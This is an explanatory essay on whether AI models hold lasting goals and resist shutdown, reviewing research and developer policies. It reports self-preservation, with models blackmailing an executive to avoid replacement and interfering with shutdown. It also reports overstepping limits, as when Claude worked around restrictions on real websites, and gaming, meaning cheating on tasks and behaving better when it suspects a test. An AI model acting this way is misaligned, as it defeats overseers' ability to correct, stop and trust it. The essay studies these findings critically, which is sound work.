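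The best objection is that the method makes agents less useful. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, compares it to a bad argument for not paying your taxes. Either you go to jail or you don't, and in both cases you would rather have kept the money. The argument ignores that not paying makes jail more likely. Similarly, an agent trained this way ignores that delaying shutdown would give it time to collect more coins. It would press the delay button only half the time, even if the delay would let it collect a thousand coins instead of one.

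Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that their measure of usefulness differs from the ordinary one, because it compares an agent only with the best it could have done in the time it had. By that measure, their grid agents did 11% to 18% better on new grids than agents trained in the usual way. Thornley argues that agents like these can also be useful in the ordinary sense, but the experiments have not tested this.

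Thorstad also doubts that developers need to accept this drawback. His dog would rather eat something disgusting than leave it, but drops it when asked. Likewise, an AI could treat an urgent request to stop as evidence that carrying on would be disastrous. He grants that the dog sometimes disobeys, but says it is not a danger to him. The comparison assumes that the AI cares at least a little about what people want. Thornley's proposal is a backup for an AI that doesn't, so whether it is worth the drawback depends on how likely the other methods are to fail.

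### What developers ask of their models

Microsoft's draft Humanist AI Code of Conduct relies mainly on rules of conduct. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026), the draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing the task. Models must accept shutdown, and they must fail at a task rather than get around the rules. When Microsoft published the draft in September 2026, it had not yet used it in training. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has argued that companies should treat an advanced model like a powerful insider who might make mistakes or come under someone else's control.

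Anthropic also asks its model Claude not to undermine human oversight. The constitution it published for Claude in January 2026 gives this priority over Claude's own ethical judgement, because training is imperfect and people may need to correct a model whose values have turned out badly. Claude may refuse to help with something it thinks is wrong, but it may not resist by lying or sabotaging the work.

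The constitution aims to give Claude good values of its own as well as rules. One reason is that a model trained only to obey would have nothing else to restrain it if it stopped obeying. Another is that people have long experience of humanlike minds and almost none of other kinds, so Anthropic is wary of making AI less humanlike than it has to. Byrnes would have some sympathy with the second reason, though he doubts that anyone yet knows how to build a humanlike AI.

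The sharpest disagreement is about whether a model should learn that its own welfare matters. Anthropic says it is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status, and in October 2026 it announced a ban on sustained, needless cruelty towards them. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, argues that AIs are not conscious and do not suffer. He called protecting model welfare "very dangerous", saying that models that learn in training that their welfare matters will be very hard to control (TechSpot, 2026, *Anthropic wants to protect its AI's feelings, but Microsoft's AI chief thinks that's a dangerous mistake*).

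Suleyman's worry is reasonable, since a model that regarded shutdown as an injury would have a reason to resist it even if it had no task to finish. But caring about oneself doesn't always lead to resistance. A politician can care about her career and still leave office when she loses an election, because she also cares about the rules. Anthropic is betting that Claude can care about both itself and the rules, and that it will put the rules first when the two conflict. Researchers could test this by training otherwise identical models with and without the message that their welfare matters, and then trying to shut them down.

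## What studies of current AI systems show

A model can put its own welfare before the rules only if it has preferences that last from one occasion to the next. It is reasonable to doubt that language models have such preferences, because a small change in a question's wording can reverse a model's answer.

### Stable preferences

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500. The list included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders because the order can affect the answer.

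If a model ranks outcomes, its choices should not be circular, like preferring tea to coffee, coffee to water and water to tea. In random sets of three outcomes, the largest models made circular choices less than 1% of the time, and smaller models made them more often.

The rankings also seemed to have a basis inside the models. A probe like the one in the Othello experiment could estimate from a model's internal activity how highly the model ranked an outcome, and the estimates were more accurate for larger models. Mazeika and colleagues asked open questions too, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models' answers matched their top-ranked option more than 60% of the time.

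GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models were less willing to accept future changes to their values, much like the cube machine, though Mazeika and colleagues say this doesn't show that the models resist such changes. However, the larger models mostly ranked outcomes lower when an AI gained power by force.

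People often say they want one thing and then do another, so *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026) made 20 models carry out the tasks they chose instead of asking about hypothetical choices. In one experiment, models chose between alphabetizing 40 words and alphabetizing 80, or between writing 20 crossword clues and writing 40. Models usually chose the shorter version more often when the task was tedious, like sorting, than when it was creative, even when both tasks required the same amount of writing. The difference was larger in more capable models.

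This looks like boredom, though it doesn't show that a model feels bored. Developers are also unlikely to have wanted it, because many customers want AI for this sort of work. The models also shared a preference for questions on the sort of abstract topics they wrote about when left to themselves, and they avoided questions whose honest answer would upset the person asking. Wang and colleagues estimate that a model would choose the more comfortable of two otherwise similar questions about 86% of the time.

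More capable models again made circular choices less often, but part of this trend may arise because some weak models tend to pick whichever option is in a particular position. When Wang and colleagues excluded the models with the strongest position bias, the trend weakened on everyday questions and became too weak to distinguish from chance on professional tasks.

*Probing the Preferences of a Language Model* (Tagliabue and Dung, 2025) compared what models said they liked with what they did. Tagliabue and Dung asked three Claude models what they would most like to talk about, then let each one explore a virtual building with four rooms full of letters. One room had letters on the model's favourite topics, and the other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model, respectively. In some sessions the favourite room cost 20 coins to enter and the criticism room cost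 2. In others the favourite room paid 2 coins and the criticism room paid 20.

The table gives the average share of letters that each model read in its favourite room. An even split between the rooms would be 25%.

| Model | No coins | Favourite room costs most | Favourite room pays least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 42% | 36% | 33% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 55% | 28% | 25% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 26% | 27% | 19% |

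Opus 4 did roughly what it had said it would like, and continued to some extent when doing so cost it coins. Sonnet 4 had a stronger preference than Opus 4 at first, but it nearly disappeared when acting on it cost coins. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had hardly any preference to begin with. These are small samples, with ten sessions for each figure, and all three models come from one company.

### Preferences that don't motivate

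In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) tested whether language models work harder for outcomes they prefer, as a person who loves pandas might write a better essay if the prize money went to saving them. They first used Mazeika and colleagues' method to rank outcomes by each of seven models' preferences, and the rankings correctly predicted 94% of the choices set aside for checking. They then gave the models writing tasks and told each model that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if its work was the best. Three other language models judged the results without knowing which outcome was at stake.

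Work that AI models wrote for a preferred outcome beat work they wrote for a less preferred one 51.2% of the time, which is no better than chance. Even the prospect of saving 1,000 lives didn't improve the writing. The models could do better, because work written after a direct appeal for effort won 76.8% of its comparisons. They also responded somewhat to the prize, since their work got worse when the prize would fund something harmful.

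A model might not believe that the sponsor exists, and Zhou and Ackerman did not test the most advanced models. But the result is a good reason not to treat a ranking as a set of motives. GPT-4o's ranking of lives by nationality is ugly, and it would be much more dangerous if the model worked to bring about what it ranked highest. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) also found that preferences estimated from models' answers to questions often failed to predict the outcomes of their play in economic games. The failure was most consistent for the amount of money the models themselves ended up with.

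Models' preference for creative work over tedious work recurs across conversations and models, which fits badly with Goldstein and Levinstein's suggestion that every conversation creates a new agent. Their other suggestion, that models have a single stable goal such as pleasing the user, would explain why models write better when asked to and avoid giving unwelcome answers, but not why they choose the shorter list of words to sort. The evidence so far points more to a collection of mild, lasting preferences than to a single hidden aim.

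### Holding together over long tasks

Soares's claim that long tasks and wanting are linked is easier to check now than in 2023, because models often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. *Business Arena* (2026) notes that the longer tests, in which agents work through whole codebases and many failed attempts, confirm that the best models can work coherently for long periods. It adds that these tests have a right answer and that conditions stay fixed while the agent works. Running Soares's vaccine factory would be harder, because floods and supplier bankruptcies would change the conditions along the way.

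Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, asked what happens when models fail. A model might fail because it consistently pursues the wrong goal, or because it is a "hot mess" whose actions serve no goal at all. To tell these apart, they gave models the same problem many times and split the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Bias is how far the average answer is from the right one, and variance is how much the answers are scattered around their average. The average squared error is the bias squared plus the variance. Suppose the right answer is 10. A model that always answers 14 has an error of 4² + 0 = 16. A model that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half is right on average, but its error is also 0² + 16 = 16. Only the first model appears to be aiming at a different answer.

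Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence". It is 0 for the steady model and 1 for the scattered one. They measured it in Claude Sonnet 4, two OpenAI models and the Qwen3 family, using science and general-knowledge questions, coding tasks and safety questions. They usually ran each problem at least 30 times.

The longer the models reasoned or acted, the more scattered their errors were. When the researchers asked Sonnet 4 about being disconnected, for instance, it responded differently almost every time. Model size had a less consistent effect. Larger Qwen3 models made less scattered errors on easy questions, but on the hardest ones their errors were as scattered as those of smaller models or slightly more so. Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI may look more like industrial accidents than like the pursuit of a bad goal.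 Their blog post gives the example of an AI that is running a nuclear power plant, gets distracted by French poetry and lets the reactor melt down.

Critics on LessWrong thought the conclusion went too far. *Anthropic’s “Hot Mess” paper overstates its case*, a post by RobertM, points out that a model can score as highly incoherent while making almost no error. If the right answer is 10, a model that answers 9.99 half the time and 10.01 the other half gets the maximum incoherence score of 1, the same as a model whose answers are widely scattered. Such a model could be very good at pursuing a goal. *Another short critique of the Anthropic hot mess paper* suggests that the link between incoherence and long reasoning may come from the questions, because a longer chain of reasoning can make more of the possible answers look plausible, whichever model is doing the reasoning. *The hot mess paper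 conflates three distinct failure modes* accepts the finding but argues that the measure combines failures with different causes and remedies.

In the discussion of RobertM's post, the researchers agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that their blog post had been sloppy. They stood by the link between coherence and task length, and argued that scattered errors are still preferable because they make a model's bad behaviour less likely to have a cumulative effect.

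That conclusion is reasonable for the tasks Hägele and colleagues studied, which mostly had clear right answers. But they themselves worry that consistent errors would become the main kind if developers trained a capable model on a badly chosen objective. The system that put a bucket over its head had such an objective, and more skill would not have fixed the problem.

The study also provides little evidence against Soares's prediction, because it examines failures and his claim was about success. An agent can get past a series of obstacles on most attempts and still fail in scattered ways on the rest. Coding agents now want things in his behavioural sense for as long as a job lasts, since they keep repairing a program until it passes its tests. But this was close to true by definition, so he deserves only modest credit for predicting it.

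The commenter who expected AI to manage long tasks without lasting goals made a riskier prediction. The deadline for good novels passed in December 2025, but a contest between novels could not have shown whether the AI that wrote them had lasting goals. So far the commenter seems closer to the truth about goals, since the studies of preferences found lasting tastes but nothing like a project that a model carries from one job to the next. However, those studies mostly used short tasks, and a model that works for months with a memory may be different.

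### Having enough

Engineers can build a machine that stops when it has enough. *Continuous Time Continuous Space Homeostatic Reinforcement Learning (CTCS-HRRL)* (2024) describes a simulated agent that learned to keep its internal resources near set levels, as an animal keeps its blood sugar within a healthy range, and kept them there however long the simulation ran. Goals like this, which an agent can miss by having too much of something as well as too little, are called homeostatic.

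In *BioBlue*, Pihlakas and colleagues (2025) tested language models on tasks that required keeping a quantity near a target over many steps, or balancing several quantities at once. The models seemed to understand what was required and often began well. In some runs, they later started pushing a quantity ever higher, or looked after one and neglected the others. They usually did not recover once this had started.

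The models understood the limit they were given but still exceeded it, which is evidence against relying on such limits to make a language model safe. The experiment does not show that the models were greedy, because each model's input included its own earlier moves, and it may have been repeating a pattern in them.

In Tagliabue and Dung's building, Claude 3.7 Sonnet similarly collected an average of 1,150 coins in ten minutes, mostly by going in and out of the room that gave the most coins. The coins had no stated use. This is weaker evidence than *BioBlue*, because nobody had told the model how many coins would be enough, and games usually reward players for collecting coins.

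Opus 4 behaved differently in one of its ten sessions. It wrote that it had to "resist the temptation to simply accumulate coins", and stopped visiting rooms for most of the remaining time. In a person, this would be a second-order desire. In a language model, it may be an imitation of how people write about temptation, but it changed what the model did. In another session, Opus 4 went in and out of the room that gave the most coins to collect them.

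### Avoiding replacement

The best-known evidence that models try to preserve themselves comes from *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025), which gave 16 models from several developers the job of handling email at fictional companies. In one scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was about to replace it and was having an affair. Many of the models threatened to expose the affair unless he cancelled the replacement. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did so in 96% of runs, and GPT-4.1 in 80%. The researchers designed the scenario to leave the model few other ways to avoid being replaced, so these figures don't show how often a model would do this in real use.

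The result has two main interpretations. In his essay for Human Progress, Boudry argues that the model was playing a role. Models like Claude are very good at continuing stories, and he thinks every detail of this one pointed towards blackmail. In the emails, a distressed colleague wrote that "we're losing our Alex in just a few hours" (Alex is the AI). Boudry quotes Seb Krier of Google DeepMind, who says that a model placed in a romance novel would produce romance in the same way. The other interpretation is that the model had a motive, a lasting tendency to protect itself or its task, and the scenario gave it an opportunity to act on that tendency.

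The readings make the same prediction about this scenario, which had both a dramatic story and a reason to resist. Researchers could separate them by varying the two independently:

| | Dramatic story | Dull paperwork |
|---|---|---|
| Resisting would help the model or its task | Both readings predict resistance | Only the motive reading does |
| Resisting would achieve nothing | Only the role-play reading does | Neither does |

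Lynch and colleagues asked Claude Opus 4 to consider whether it was in a test or a real situation. It blackmailed in 55.1% of the runs in which it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those in which it wrote that it was being tested. This is some evidence against the simplest version of the role-play reading, because a model that was only telling a story would not be expected to behave better when it recognized the story as fiction. But the figures depend on what the model wrote about its situation, and a model that is role-playing may write that the situation is real as part of the story. Training might also have taught it to behave well in anything that looks like a test.

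Schlatter, Weinstein-Raun and Ladish (2025), in *Shutdown Resistance in Large Language Models*, gave models a series of simple problems and warned them partway through that the computer was going to shut down. Some models interfered with the shutdown so that they could finish, even when their instructions told them to allow it. In the worst case, this happened in 97% of runs. This experiment is more informative than ones with dramatic scenarios because the models had no thriller plot to follow.

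But the models may not have cared about survival either. A shutdown would have stopped them from finishing their work, as with the coffee robot. Kimi K3 likewise gave its unfinished task as the reason for putting off a genuine request to stop. Clearer instructions to allow the shutdown made resistance less common, which suggests that some models had prioritized the wrong instruction. Wording that mentioned the model's own survival also affected the results, which gives the role-play reading some support too.

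Models probably persist at tasks because training rewards persistence, and probably also show a fear of death learned from human stories when a situation resembles one. Developers could address the persistence by training models to treat a shutdown as an acceptable end to a task, and the fear by keeping melodrama out of the models' instructions. They can't rely on careful instructions alone, because models working in real offices may still encounter affairs and layoffs. Boudry accepts that role-play can do the same harm as deceit, and he advises people not to give today's agents unrestricted access to their email or bank accounts.

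### Emotion-like states

Asking a model how it feels is not a good way to find out, because its answers can change with the prompt. Tagliabue and Dung gave four models a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure wellbeing, with 42 statements on topics such as purpose in life and self-acceptance. Total scores range from 42 to 294. When they also asked Claude Opus 4 to put its answers in a block of computer code, its average score rose from 178 to 204, though formatting wouldn't normally affect a person's sense of purpose. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's rose from 210 to 253 when it first had to judge whether a conversation between two unhappy people was suitable for a newspaper.

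Each wording still produced fairly consistent answers, even though the model responded to every statement separately and could not see its other answers. Tagliabue and Dung compare this to turning a radio dial slightly and getting a different, clear station. The pattern fits the idea that a model can play many characters, each with its own level of contentment, better than the idea that one contented or miserable model lies behind them all.

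Researchers can also examine and alter a model's internal activity. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (2026), Anthropic's researchers found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to particular emotions, such as calm and desperation. When they strengthened the desperation pattern, the model became more likely to blackmail someone to avoid being shut down, and to cheat on programming tasks that it could not solve honestly.

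This is stronger evidence than a questionnaire because the researchers changed the state and saw the behaviour change. But it doesn't show that Claude feels desperate, because a pattern that represents desperation might affect the next word the way an author's idea of a desperate character affects the next line of dialogue. The experiment therefore fits both the role-play reading and the motive reading.

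This finding makes the argument for hope harder to state. Optimists who say that machines lack feelings usually assume that machines also lack the effects feelings have on behaviour. Desperation leads people to cut corners and make threats, and something in this model that may involve no experience at all had a similar effect. Yudkowsky and Soares expected machines to get the benefits of feelings by other means, such as calculation. A language model seems to have picked up some of the harmful effects too, presumably from the people it learned to imitate.

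### What happens in use

Simulations leave open how models behave when the consequences are real. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) provides some evidence. It reports that during tests and the company's own work, Claude took actions nobody intended on real websites, some of them run by US government agencies. In most cases, Claude met a restriction and worked around it instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but cut off live internet access for all its internal evaluations.

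These incidents look more like Soares's account of long tasks, in which a rule is one more obstacle, than like a struggle for survival. They need not involve a fear of death or a desire for status, so they count against the view that a machine without those drives will stay within its limits. They are also far from a takeover, since the model was trying to finish its task and the company could still cut off its access.

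Cheating is a better test of Byrnes's claim that search makes systems ruthless by default, because a ruthless system should cheat whenever cheating would help it succeed. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker* from the security company Gray Swan (December 2026), which covers 25 scenarios, measured how often models cheat. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. At the high end, Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

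The worst model cheated nearly 80 times as often as the best. Two Google models cheated at very different rates, so a company's general approach can't explain all of the difference. GPT-6.2 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 are among the most capable models, which counts against the idea that models inevitably become more ruthless as they become more powerful. Byrnes could answer that the best results show what developers can achieve by taking special steps. That is reasonable, but we can't learn from tests on current models whether the same steps would work on a superintelligence.

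A model may cheat rarely because it doesn't want to, or because it can tell that someone is checking. The second possibility is serious, because Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far less often when it said it was in a test. And if models cheated at work at the 0.8% rate found in Gray Swan's scenarios, they would still cheat in 8,000 of every million tasks.

In October 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and less because of safeguards or training in good behaviour. It called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment", and was not confident that the report's methods would have detected a higher risk. If METR is right, models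 have been safe so far more because their abilities are limited than because of how they want things, and developers are working hard to increase those abilities.
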